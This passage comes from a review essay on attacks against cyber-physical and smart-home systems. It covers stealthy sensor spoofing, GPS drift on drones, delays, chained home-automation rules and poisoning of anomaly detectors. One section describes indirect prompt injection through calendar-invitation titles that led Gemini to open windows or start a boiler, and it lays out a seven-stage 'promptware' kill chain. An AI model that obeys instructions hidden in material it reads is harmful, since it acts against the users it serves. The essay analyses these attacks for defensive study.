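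The attacker replaces the image with G(x − s), the view from the false state, and shifts the other readings to match. In one version, s follows the machine's dynamics, as in the example above. In another, the attacker updates s using an estimate of the machine's true state, which helps hide the attack when the dynamics are nonlinear, that is, when the machine's response is not simply proportional to its state.

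They call an attack stealthy within a margin η if, for every possible detector, the chance of an alarm during the attack exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most η. With η = 0.05, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the attack at most 10% of the time. The attack meets this standard if:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/(1 − η²))

P is the probability distribution of the readings without the attack, Q is the distribution with it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two differ. For η = 0.05, the divergence must stay below about 0.0025 however long the attack lasts. An earlier definition allowed the divergence to grow steadily with time, so a detector that ran for long enough could find the attack.

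Khazraei and colleagues show that such attacks exist when the machine is unstable enough on its own but stable under its controller, provided its behaviour doesn't change too sharply. How unstable the machine is determines how far and how fast the attacker can push it.

A controller that corrects disturbances quickly can help hide the attack, because the false offset does not cancel perfectly in a nonlinear system. Each step leaves a small mismatch in the readings, which the controller then reduces as it would any other disturbance. If each new mismatch is at most m and the controller halves what remains at every step, the total stays below 2m. If the controller removes only a tenth per step, the total can approach 10m. This effect disappears when both the machine and the controller are linear. A slower controller might expose the attack more readily, but that is a poor reason to install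 one, because it would cope worse with wind, bumps and other ordinary disturbances.

These conditions are sufficient for a machine to be vulnerable, but not necessary. Khazraei and colleagues say that stability without control can protect a machine, but they do not prove it in general. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) cites a sharper result for linear machines with bounded random disturbances. If the attacker controls all the sensors, harmful stealthy attacks exist exactly when the machine is unstable.

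Khazraei and colleagues also simulated attacks on two systems. One was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright, with a neural network that estimated the rod's angle from camera images. The attacker started with a very small offset and drove the rod into an unsafe position while the detector's signal looked normal.

The other was a car keeping to its lane at 25 metres per second, or about 56 mph. The attack started with offsets of 1 millimetre in position and 0.001 radians in heading. The heading error alone adds about 2.5 cm of sideways movement per second, or 75 cm in 30 seconds. Across 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it. The attacker could also decide whether the car went left or right by choosing the sign of the initial offset.

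Hiding an attack from anomaly detectors makes it slower. The hidden attack needs 40 seconds to move the car one metre. The dirt-like road patch that Sato and colleagues designed could push a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds, but they did not require it to deceive every possible anomaly detector.

### What the attacker has to know and control

In the one-number example, the attacker needs to know a. If a is 1.1 but the attacker uses 1.08, then after 50 steps the machine is about 48 cm off course and the readings are wrong by about 1.6 cm. That error might go unnoticed with a noisy sensor, but a precise one would reveal it. Khazraei and Pajic find that when the attacker has only partial knowledge, how stealthy the attack is depends on how accurate that knowledge is. They also find that attacks on simpler machines require less knowledge. For a linear machine, the attacker needs to know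 how the state evolves and how the sensors measure it, but not how the controller works.

Even copies of a mass-produced device, which an attacker could buy and study, differ in weight, tyre wear and battery charge.

Controlling the sensors is often the harder requirement. In the example, if one sensor still measures the true position, its reading will differ from the falsified one by 117 cm after 50 steps. A thermostat may have only one thermometer, which makes the requirement easy to meet. A car may combine cameras, wheel sensors, satellite positioning and a map, and an attacker with a single point of access may not reach them all.

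Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that physical spoofing may not produce the false images their attack requires. They expect the attacker to alter the camera's firmware or driver software, or to intercept the camera's connection to the controller, and they cite cases of people installing custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla systems. Someone with that much access may also be able to send steering commands directly, which would be simpler but easier to notice.

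Other devices are easier to attack than those the theory describes. If a cheap thermostat has no anomaly detector, for example, the attacker does not need to imitate the room's dynamics. The theory covers attacks meant to evade a good detector, so it is little help in judging how easily someone could attack a device without one.

### Drones that drift off course

*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) removes most of these requirements for drones. The attacker falsifies only the GPS position and does not need a model of the drone. The attacker adds an error that grows at a constant rate, and the drone moves in the opposite direction to compensate. In the paper's model, the other sensors track how the drone tilts and turns. Their readings are the same whether it hovers or drifts at a constant speed, so the attacker does not need to falsify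 them.

In a simulation, the drone flew around a square with sides of 100 metres. The GPS error grew by about 5 cm per second, and the drone finished 10 metres from its intended endpoint. At that rate, a 10-metre deviation takes about 200 seconds to build up. Across 5,000 runs, the alarm rates of two detectors barely changed. The claim that the attack is stealthy against any detector applies only to detectors that use the same sensors. A downward-facing camera that measured ground speed might expose the drift.

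*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the attacker. (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems such as GPS.) In simulations with ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, the paper tested a monitor that tracks the gap between predicted and reported positions. The monitor detected the attack in all 20 runs at each drift rate from 2 to 20 cm per second, including 5 cm per second, and in all ten runs at 1 cm per second. At 0.5 cm per second it detected only one in ten, no better than its false-alarm rate of one in ten flights without an attack.

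The results for 5 cm per second conflict, but the tests used different detectors and false-alarm rates. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic set their rate at 0.1%, while the ArduPilot monitor's target was 5%. A detector set to allow more false alarms can catch smaller changes. The sensor noise and position-estimating software may also have affected the results.

The ArduPilot result suggests a practical limit on stealth. At 0.5 cm per second, an attacker needs about 33 minutes to move a drone 10 metres, which is longer than many small drones can fly. Slow drift is more dangerous for a machine that operates for days without an independent position check. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that many detectors react quickly to a sudden jump but raise no alarm for a long time under slow drift. A detector that keeps learning from new data may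 also learn to treat the drift as normal, which is a form of gradual poisoning.

Tests on physical drones do not necessarily test stealth. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes attacks that used false GPS data, replayed recordings and altered commands on a custom-built drone. The attacks caused visible anomalies in the drone's readings and behaviour, but the researchers wanted examples for a detector to recognise and did not design the attacks to follow the drone's dynamics.

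### Delay as an attack

An attacker can also mislead a controller by delaying its readings without changing them. A car at 30 mph covers about 13.4 metres per second, so with an extra delay of 100 milliseconds it travels another 1.3 metres on old information. An alarm that checks only for implausible values may miss the delay, because every value was correct when measured, but a reliable timestamp would reveal it.

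Late readings can make a controller overcorrect. In the one-number model, suppose that the controller uses a reading from d steps ago:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

With a = 1.1 and k = 0.6, the machine settles if the readings are one step old. If they are two steps old, it swings back and forth, and the swings slowly grow. A machine with a = 0.9 and k = 0.4 corrects deviations equally fast when its readings are fresh, but it tolerates delays of up to three steps and no longer settles at four. An unstable machine is therefore less tolerant of delay, as well as more vulnerable to false readings.

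If the attacker blocks all the readings and the controller stops sending commands, the deviation of the machine with a = 1.1 doubles about every seven steps, while the machine with a = 0.9 returns to its normal position on its own.

Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) warn in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that delays of even milliseconds can matter in some industrial systems. The harm depends on how fast the process changes. The temperature of a heated room hardly changes in 100 milliseconds, while a balancing robot may need several corrections in that time.

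### Five kinds of attack on a small robot car

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared attacks on timing with attacks on images and commands. They used two small research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, but published measurements only from the Yahboom. A neural network selected a target point from images of the road ahead, and a simple controller converted that point into a steering command.

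They tested five classes of attack:

- The fast gradient sign method altered each camera image once.
- Projected gradient descent altered images in repeated small steps.
- Man-in-the-middle attacks changed the images before they reached the network, or the steering values after they left it.
- Denial of service delayed or dropped camera frames.
- Phantom attacks projected false lane lines onto the track.

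Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving and then eight under attack. The researchers made ten runs for each version of an attack. They measured steering deviation as the average difference between the steering value under attack and the mean value in runs without an attack. They also recorded the time needed to process each frame and the frames per second.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
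|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Noise added to images | 0.20 | +8% | −1% |
| Synthetic images substituted | 0.34 | +9% | −1% |
| Steering values replaced | 0.72 | +2% | About 0% |
| Frames delayed | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75% |
| Frames dropped | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| False lane lines projected | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |

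Denial of service cut the frame rate by three quarters but barely changed the steering. The steering deviated by 0.07 to 0.08, about four times the normal level but far less than under any other attack. This might suggest that the car could tolerate late information.

Comparing each steering value with an overall average cannot support that conclusion, because it detects unusual steering but not necessarily late steering. A car that receives the correct command for a bend half a second late turns in the wrong place, although the steering value itself is normal. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the car's path or whether it left its lane.

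The test speed of 1 to 2 metres per second also made delay less dangerous. Cutting the camera's nominal 30 frames per second by 75% leaves one frame every 133 milliseconds. The small car moves 13 to 27 cm in that time, but a car at 30 mph moves 1.8 metres. The researchers created the delays inside the car's software, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could cause them over a network.

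For the gradient attacks, the researchers allowed changes equivalent to about 57 brightness steps out of 255, compared with the usual limit of 8. Projected gradient descent started from random noise of up to that size and then took ten steps, each a hundredth of that size. Most of the change was therefore noise, so the attack is weak evidence of what a carefully designed image could do. Its calculations also ran on the car's own computer, which explains the very long processing time. An attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would not slow the car in this way.

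Replacing the steering values had the largest average effect, but the effect varied greatly between runs and the attack did not involve fooling the model. The experiment also does not show whether feedback enlarged any of the errors, because an average over eight seconds can hide whether a deviation grew, stayed constant or shrank.

### Finding out how common the dangerous case is

A survey of devices in use would be a useful start. For each device, engineers would record whether a deviation grows, persists or fades without control, and how quickly. They would also record which sensors an attacker could reach through one weakness, whether any independent sensor could contradict them, and how often something resets the error, such as a robot returning to its charging dock. A device is dangerous if an attacker can cause harm before the next reset and before an alarm is likely.

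Experiments could then test whether instability makes the difference. A balancing robot with retractable side wheels would suit this test, because a small tilt grows when the wheels are up, but the robot stays upright by itself when they are down. Researchers could use the same cameras, vision model and controller in both conditions, and test each condition with identical false readings and with an attack designed for it. An outside camera system would record the true tilt. If the control theorists are right, the error should grow much faster with the wheels up. Similar growth in both conditions would support Ma and colleagues' broader claim.

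The detectors would need the same false-alarm rate in every test, because the two drone studies show how hard it is to compare results otherwise. For attacks on timing, researchers could increase the delay at several driving speeds until the car left its lane, while recording its path and steering commands.

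## Whether one misreading spreads to other devices

Suppose a robot vacuum starts cleaning while a family is out. The heating system's motion detector reports movement, the occupancy model returns "occupied", and the boiler heats an empty house. If the family has also set the patio door to unlock when someone moves in the hall, the vacuum can unlock it, and a burglar could get in. The motion detector's reading is correct, but the heating system and the lock both respond as if a person had moved.

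Researchers disagree about whether connecting devices makes such mistakes more or less dangerous. Celik, Tan and McDaniel, who built a monitoring system for smart homes, argue that interactions among devices are often the real cause of safety violations. Ma and colleagues worry similarly about fleets of robots. But connection also gives a system more readings to compare. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* that combining data from several devices can filter out noise and other errors, although their paper describes an attack on such a system.

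Whether one misreading spreads depends largely on how the devices are connected. It can spread when one device's rule triggers another's, when a device changes the surroundings that another measures, or when several devices contribute to a shared estimate. Devices that train together can also pass on poisoned updates, which are a separate problem from a single false reading.

### Rules that trigger one another

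Smart-home platforms let people install apps that follow the pattern "if this happens, do that". Two apps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one app that turns on the lights when a sensor detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on, which together would lock the residents in during a fire.

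A programmer can find this chain by reading the code, because the same light appears in both apps' code. Chains that run through the physical surroundings are harder to find. For example, one app may turn on a heater every evening and another may open the window when the room gets hot. The heater can cause the window to open by warming the room, but neither app's code refers to the other's device.

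Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, built a tool, IoTMon, to look for such chains:

1. It reads each app's source code and extracts the trigger and the action.
2. It analyses the wording of the apps' descriptions to work out which physical quantities they involve. The researchers ended up with seven: temperature, humidity, illumination, location, motion, smoke and water leaks.
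3. It links two apps if the action of one and the trigger of the other involve the same quantity, or the same shared setting, such as a switch or the home's "away" mode.

IoTMon found 162 hidden chains in 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and rated 37 highly risky. The rating measures how far a chain departs from what single official apps normally do, so an unusual chain scores as risky whether or not it could hurt anyone. The tool also works only from code and descriptions, so it would link a heater to a thermometer even if they were in different rooms.

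### Testing the links in real homes

In *IOTSAFE*, Ding, Hu and Cheng checked possible links by switching devices on and watching the sensors. In a typical three-room home, their analysis of the apps suggested 130 possible interactions, but only 39 (30%) were real. Whether a device affects a sensor depends on the distance between them and on time. A lamp affects a light sensor at once, while a toaster sets off a smoke alarm only if it runs for long enough.

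Ozmen and colleagues looked for combinations of apps that would break a safety rule. Their tool, IoTSeer, uses equations that describe how each device changes the temperature, sound, light, humidity or motion around it. They fitted these equations to about 30 minutes of measurements per device. The tool simulates the apps starting at different times and searches for timings that break the rule.

A test in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 popular apps found 16 violations. The researchers reproduced all of them on the real devices.

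| What set off the chain | Violations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the robot vacuum | 5 | The door unlocked, the heater, lights or TV came on, or the system called the owner |
| Noise of the waste disposal unit | 3 | The lights or TV came on, or the system called the owner |
| Sound of the TV | 2 | The lights came on, or the system called the owner |
| Combined noise of air conditioner, washer and dryer | 3 | The lights or TV came on, or the system called the owner |
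| Combined light of a bulb and the TV | 1 | The lights went off |
| Cooling by the air conditioner | 1 | A light came on in sleep mode |
| Movement of the vacuum, then warmth from the heater | 1 | A light came on in away mode |

Only one of the 16 violations unlocked a door. Another turned on the heater, and the other 14 affected only the lights, the TV or calls to the owner. Such effects are mostly a nuisance, although the lights can reveal whether anyone is at home.

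The unlocked door is still a serious weakness. Starting the vacuum unlocks the door, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in the vacuum's app instead of defeating the lock. An attacker who has learned about the devices by eavesdropping on network traffic could even wait for the owner to leave, which starts the vacuum automatically.

According to Ozmen and colleagues, IoTMon would have found only two of the 16 violations and raised 18 false alarms. The false alarms are consistent with the finding in *IOTSAFE* that most possible links are not real. The missed violations are a less fair test of IoTMon, because 14 of the 16 break rules about unintended effects that Ozmen and colleagues introduced themselves. Reproducing all 16 violations shows that IoTSeer raised no false alarms in this house, but not that it found every dangerous chain.

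Chains also change when people move devices around their homes. After the researchers moved the TV, the light sensor and the sound sensors, three of the channels that had caused violations no longer did, and two new ones appeared. Both an attacker's knowledge of a home and the owner's safety check can therefore become outdated.

These apps follow fixed rules, so the results show how one component's mistake spreads, but not how often an attacker could fool a learned model into making the first mistake. A camera that reliably distinguished vacuums from people would have broken six of the 16 chains, but an attacker could then have tried to fool the camera's model.

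Residents can be part of a chain too. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, simulated a one-room home with ten safety rules and had language models stand in for residents and choose device settings every half hour. Violations were much more common than in the automated home. The study is weak evidence about real people, and it used small models from 2023 and no attacker. Its instructions also coded a closed window as 1 and an open one as 0, while 1 meant "on" for every other device, so some of the window violations may be mix-ups over the code.

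### What a second sensor adds

A chain can break at any link, so a long chain is less likely to reach the end. Suppose that a false event fools the first device with probability 0.9, that the first device's output triggers a second with probability 0.7, and that the second device's actuator then acts with probability 0.5. The chance that the false event reaches the actuator is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, or 31.5%

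Branches work in the opposite direction. The vacuum in the test house set off five apps. If five branches share the first link and then each succeed independently with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, the chance that at least one actuator acts is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.65⁵) = 0.80, or 80%

If a second sensor has to agree before the actuator in the original chain can act, the false event succeeds with probability 0.315 × q, where q is the chance that the attack fools the second sensor when the rest of the chain has worked. If the second sensor errs independently 10% of the time, q is 0.1 and the result is 3.15%. If the stimulus that fools the first sensor has a 50% chance of fooling the second, the result is 15.75%. If it always fools both, the second sensor makes no difference and the result stays at 31.5%.

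Averages like these describe a random fault better than a planned attack. In a particular house, a heater either warms a certain thermometer enough to trigger an app or it doesn't. If 30% of possible links are real, as in the three-room home, and links are independent, a random chain of three has a 2.7% chance of working, but an attacker who has studied the house will choose a chain that works.

The value of q is therefore the main uncertainty. Physical event verification uses other sensors to check whether a reported event left the expected traces. Opening a window, for example, usually lets in outside air and street noise. If an attacker sends only a false "window open" message, those traces will be missing, which suggests that the report is false. To evade the check, the attacker could also fake the traces or use a real stimulus that produces them.

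Ding and colleagues give an example of how easily such a check can fail. An app opens a window when the room is hotter than 85 °F (about 29 °C), and the owner adds a rule that the window must stay shut when nobody is home. This should stop a burglar who can only turn up the heating. But another app marks the home as occupied whenever the motion sensor detects movement. If the burglar can also start the robot vacuum, its movement triggers the sensor, the home is marked as occupied, and the window opens.

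Temperature and motion sensors measure different quantities, so they might well fail independently by accident, but here their failures are linked because the attacker can cause both readings. A check based on the location of the residents' phones would be harder to defeat this way, since neither a heater nor a vacuum moves a phone.

Checking a camera against a laser-based lidar may help catch some attacks, since one that puts coloured stripes across the camera's image need not disturb the lidar. But both sensors observe the same objects, so a single object whose shape and surface misled both would defeat the check. Separate failure rates for the two sensors are not enough to estimate how likely this is. Researchers have to measure how often the lidar fails when the same attack has fooled the camera.

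Requiring two sensors to agree has drawbacks too. If each detects 95% of real events independently, both detect only about 90%, which is a poor trade-off for a smoke alarm. The second sensor may also report too late. Ding and colleagues found that two common home sensors report temperature only every 8 to 60 minutes, depending on the model and settings. And a room can keep warming after the heater is off. In their example, an infant's room passes the 82 °F limit at which the heater switches off, reaches 85 °F and stays there for about half an hour.

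### Many devices, one estimate

Some systems combine readings from many devices instead of using one device to check another. Luo and colleagues simulated 20 devices that report to a fusion centre, a computer that uses all the readings to choose between two answers. The attacker controls some of the devices and sees the centre's past decisions, but does not know how the centre makes them.

The attacker first trains a neural network to predict the centre's decision from the readings of the controlled devices alone. The controlled devices report honestly most of the time, which helps them avoid detection. They send false reports when the network's prediction is uncertain, because the other devices are probably giving mixed readings too, and false reports are then more likely to change the decision.

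A simple majority vote shows why waiting helps. Suppose the attacker controls 8 of the 20 devices. If 11 of the 12 honest devices agree, they win by 11 votes to 9. If only 9 agree, the attacker's 8 devices can vote with the other 3 and win by 11 to 9. The cross-check works here only if the evidence is clear enough for nearly all the honest devices to agree.

In the simulation, the centre used a standard classifier instead of a vote. When the attacker controlled 8 of the 20 devices, up to 83% of attacks changed the centre's decision. That is 40% of the devices, though Luo and colleagues describe it as a small portion. The success rate counts only the rounds in which the attacker chose to act. If the attacker acted in 100 of 1,000 rounds and succeeded in 83, it would have changed 8.3% of all decisions.

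The readings came from random number generators, and no machine acted on the decisions, so this is a component-level result. Still, it shows that the number of sensors is a poor measure of protection, because an attacker who controls eight sensors pushes all their readings in the same direction, whereas faulty sensors would often err in different directions.

Robot teams share estimates to move together. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, flew two small drones that had to stay 90 cm apart. Each drone used a learned detector to find a ground robot in its camera image and estimated its own position from the robot's size and location in the image. The drones then exchanged these positions over Wi-Fi and adjusted their flight. If one drone reported a false position, the other could move to correct a spacing error that did not exist.

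The researchers disturbed only the second drone's detector, in 15 of 16 runs of about 35 seconds each. They made it miss the ground robot in a chosen share of cases or added false detections close to the true one. These errors simulated the effects that altered images might have, but the researchers did not craft any such images.

| Disturbance to the second drone's detector | Error in the drones' spacing |
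|---|---|
| None | 6 cm |
| Misses the ground robot 80% of the time | 10 cm |
| Misses the ground robot 95% of the time | 62 cm |
| False detections, shifted by 15% | 12 cm |
| False detections, shifted by 30% | 20 cm |
| False detections, shifted by 45% | 25 cm |
| False detections, shifted by 75% | 21 cm |

At a miss rate of 80%, the error was only 4 cm larger than without an attack. The drone used a Kalman filter, which predicts the drone's position from its last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives. With about 29 steps per second, a miss rate of 80% leaves a correction every 0.18 seconds on average. At 95%, the average gap is 0.7 seconds, so prediction errors have much longer to grow.

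This supports the argument that a system can filter out a model's errors, up to a point. Even at the smallest shift, false positions did more harm than most of the missing ones. When a detection is missing, the filter relies on its own prediction, but a plausible false detection pulls it in the wrong direction. The filter rejects measurements that are too far from its prediction, which may be why a shift of 75% did no more damage than one of 45%. In the run with a 30% shift, the step that selects measurements failed after about 11 seconds and the drones drifted well out of position.

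The study does not show how errors would spread through a larger team. With only two drones, there is no majority to outvote a bad report, and the researchers had left out a component meant to detect compromised robots. They ran each setting once. The drones' speed readings came from an external motion-capture system, which is probably more accurate than the sensors a small drone would carry. The published error compares the intended spacing with the spacing the drones estimated, so it may miss some of the real drift.

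### When text becomes a command

Language-model assistants add another connection because they read messages from strangers and can operate devices. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes using this attack to operate devices in a home through Gemini, Google's assistant.

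Gemini used a main model, the orchestrator, to plan each task and call on specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Google had tried to keep these agents apart. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and an agent's working material stayed private, so the orchestrator saw only its output. The attack worked without breaking either rule:

1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the event could appear in the calendar before the victim had accepted it.
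2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent fetched the event titles and passed them to the orchestrator, as it was supposed to.
4. The instructions in the title told the orchestrator to wait for an everyday reply, such as a word of thanks, and then to use the home agent.
5. The victim thanked Gemini, and the orchestrator had the home agent open the windows, start the boiler or turn on the lights.

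The calendar agent's output led the orchestrator to start the home agent. The wait in step 4 also means that the assistant acts some time after it reads the stranger's text. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, explain that such delays get around restrictions that bar an assistant from changing its plan after reading untrusted material. By the time the instruction takes effect, the user has made a new request.

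Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, counting variants, against Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The attacks included deleting calendar events, leaking emails and streaming video of the user. The researchers used their own accounts and filmed the results. The videos show the attacks could work on released products, but the researchers gave no success rate over repeated attempts.

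### The risk assessment and Google's response

The researchers adapted a risk-scoring method from a car cybersecurity standard. They rated the likelihood of each attack by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. An attacker needs only a laptop (3), ordinary computing skills (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day's preparation (3). The attack can happen at any time (3) and relies on something the user does often (2). The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". This rating measures how easy an attack is, not how often criminals have tried it.

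The impact score was the worst of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Opening the windows was rated a critical risk, the highest level, because someone could photograph the resident, violating their privacy. The danger of burglary alone would have put it one level lower. Starting the boiler and turning on the lights were rated high risks.

Nassi and colleagues state that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list has 10 out of 14, which is 71%. Both figures depend on ratings that are judgements, and a small change in a score can alter some of them. With a set of proposed defences in place, the researchers lower the average likelihood score to 7/6, or 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and opening the windows becomes a medium risk. One extra point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and return the risk to high.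 The researchers based the lower average on an estimate of how hard the defences would be to bypass, and did not test it with new attacks.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop countermeasures. In a June 2025 statement, Google said it had extended user confirmation for sensitive actions, including device control, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. It had tested these defences by repeating the original attacks and many variations. The tests were internal, so the statement is not independent evidence of how well the defences work. Google described the techniques as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working on its products.

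Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, place such attacks in a wider pattern. They argue that prompt injection has grown from a trick for changing a chatbot's answer into a way of delivering malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

- Initial access puts the attacker's instructions in front of the model.
- Privilege escalation gets the model to ignore its safety limits.
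- Reconnaissance finds out what the assistant can reach.
- Persistence stores the instructions so that they outlast the session.
- Command and control lets the attacker send new orders.
- Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, apps or users.
- Actions on objective do the intended damage.

An attack can skip or merge stages. The calendar attack gains access through the invitation, moves sideways from the calendar to the home agent, and ends by operating the boiler or the window. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. In their abstract they count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages, but in their introduction they count at least 15. By either count, multi-stage attacks are possible on working products. The number of stages doesn't measure harm, though, because an attack with only a few stages can still open a window.

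### A perception error or a failure of permissions?

Gemini recognized the words of the calendar title correctly, as the smart speakers did with commands sent by laser. But the orchestrator treated text from a stranger as a request from its user, which makes this a clear case of cascade misinterpretation. Brodt and colleagues trace prompt injection to language models' inability to distinguish reliably between instructions and data.

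It was also a failure of permissions, because the software let a model that had just read a stranger's text operate the windows without anyone's approval. If the home agent had needed the user's approval for every action after reading outside material, the title would still have misled the orchestrator, but the windows would have stayed shut unless the user agreed. A model that never confused data with instructions would also have stopped the attack, but if Brodt and colleagues are right, nobody can yet build one. Restricting permissions is therefore the more dependable defense.

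The patio door has the same fault, although it doesn't use a language model. Its rule unlocks it when anything moves. A better motion detector would filter out the vacuum, but it would be safer not to treat movement as proof that a resident has come home.

When the assistant asks for confirmation, the user acts as the second sensor in the chain. This check, too, depends on independence, here the user's independence from the injected text. The user may not have read the calendar title, and should find a plain question about opening the windows strange just after thanking the assistant. The check weakens if the injected text can change how the assistant words the question. It also weakens with use, because someone who approves ten harmless requests a day may approve the eleventh without reading it.

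## Whether a changing environment helps the attacker

Checking a device's readings requires an estimate of what is normal, which changes over time. Families spend more time indoors in winter, sensors collect dust, and a person who used to commute may start working from home. A fixed occupancy model becomes less accurate, so its owner may retrain it on recent data. Researchers disagree about whether changing conditions help attackers or defenders. Ma and colleagues argue that change reduces safety margins, while Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that it can also disrupt an attack.

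### Four changes that can look alike

A one-third drop in the living room's motion count could have at least four causes, each requiring a different response.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | The family spends summer evenings in the garden, so low counts are more common but mean the same as before | Check the model's accuracy on low counts |
| Changed relation between inputs and answers | Someone now works at a desk in the room, so a low count no longer means that it is empty | Retrain with new labels |
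| Ageing sensor | Dust on the lens makes the detector miss some movements | Clean or replace the sensor |
| Deliberate manipulation | An attacker suppresses some of the counts | Find the source and keep the data out of training |

Retraining is the right response to the second cause. If the lens is dusty, the retrained model works only until someone wipes the lens, and if an attacker has manipulated the sensor, retraining may be what the attacker wants.

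Xu and Li instead classify unusual inputs by how they arise. They separate natural drift, such as that caused by ageing sensors, from adversarial examples and from unfamiliar inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because they come from a new type of device. All three can raise a detector's suspicion score, and the score alone usually cannot identify the cause. Xu and Li therefore recommend starting with low-effort responses, such as taking another sample or comparing several sources, before cutting off a device.

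Drift is unintentional, unlike an attack, but it could help an attacker by moving inputs closer to ones the model gets wrong, by hiding manipulation among legitimate changes, or by making the owner retrain on data that the attacker can influence.

### Waiting for a weak moment

The four-reading occupancy model from the first worked example returned "occupied" because its sum, 0.17, was positive. The absolute values of its weights added up to 2.0, so an attacker had to change every reading by more than 0.085 to make the sum negative. If dust lowers the first reading by 0.2, the sum falls to 0.07, and the attacker only has to change each reading by just over 0.035. If a new habit instead raises the first reading by 0.2, the attacker has to change each reading by more than 0.135.

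Drift can make a given input easier or harder to attack. An attacker who can observe the system can take advantage of this by waiting until the model's margin on that input is small, but a patch or signal prepared months earlier may no longer suit the conditions.

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that drift could make adversarial changes more effective against network intrusion detectors or, in rare cases, less effective.

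An attacker can hide among legitimate changes more easily when the detector has to tolerate more variation. Suppose a room's daily average temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C within a typical week and 2 °C over a whole year. A detector that raises an alarm at three standard deviations would react to a shift of 0.9 °C if engineers calibrated it on the week, but only to a shift of 6 °C if they calibrated it on the year. Using the year avoids false alarms in spring but lets an attacker make much larger changes undetected. Xu and Li also warn that attackers may use natural drift as cover, but they do not test this.

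A detector that keeps learning avoids this compromise because it can adapt to seasonal changes and stay sensitive to sudden ones. However, it learns from whatever data it accepts.

### Moving the detector's baseline

Consider a detector that raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations from its mean. Each week it updates the mean from the readings that raised no alarm:

new mean = old mean + 0.2 × (average of new readings − old mean)

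The mean starts at 0, and all values are in units of the original standard deviation, which the detector does not update. An attacker who controls every reading keeps them 2.9 above the current mean, just inside the limit. The mean then rises by 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58 a week, or 5.8 in ten weeks. A reading of 5 would have raised an alarm at the start, but the detector accepts it after four weeks, when the mean has reached 2.32.

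An attacker who controls only a quarter of the readings raises the mean by 0.2 × 0.25 × 2.9 = 0.145 in the first week. If that continued, the shift after ten weeks would be 1.45. But if the honest readings stay around 0, they pull the mean back, and the pull strengthens as the mean rises. For a mean of m, the weekly change is:

0.145 − 0.15m

The mean reaches only 0.78 after ten weeks and never passes 0.97. The shift of 1.45 occurs only if the honest readings move along with the mean.

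| Share the attacker controls | Honest readings | Shift after ten weeks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None reach the detector | 5.8 | None |
| A quarter | Move with the mean | 1.45 | None |
| A quarter | Stay around 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 5% | Stay around 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

If the honest data do not shift, an attacker who controls a quarter of the readings can never get the detector to accept a reading of 5, because the detector's upper limit stays below 4.

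Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove the general result for detectors that measure how far new data lie from a running average. If ν is the attacker's share of the data and r is the distance at which the detector raises an alarm, the expected shift never exceeds:

r × ν / (1 − ν)

For ν = 0.25 this is a third of r, and the attacker needs half of the data to move the mean by a full r. The result assumes the detector keeps accepting all the honest data. In practice, some honest readings start to raise alarms as the mean moves, so they drop out of training and no longer pull the mean back. At a mean of 0.97, about 2% of normally distributed honest readings would raise alarms, compared with 0.3% at the start. Kloft and Laskov show that the attacker's gain stays limited if the system stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state whenever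 false alarms exceed a low threshold.

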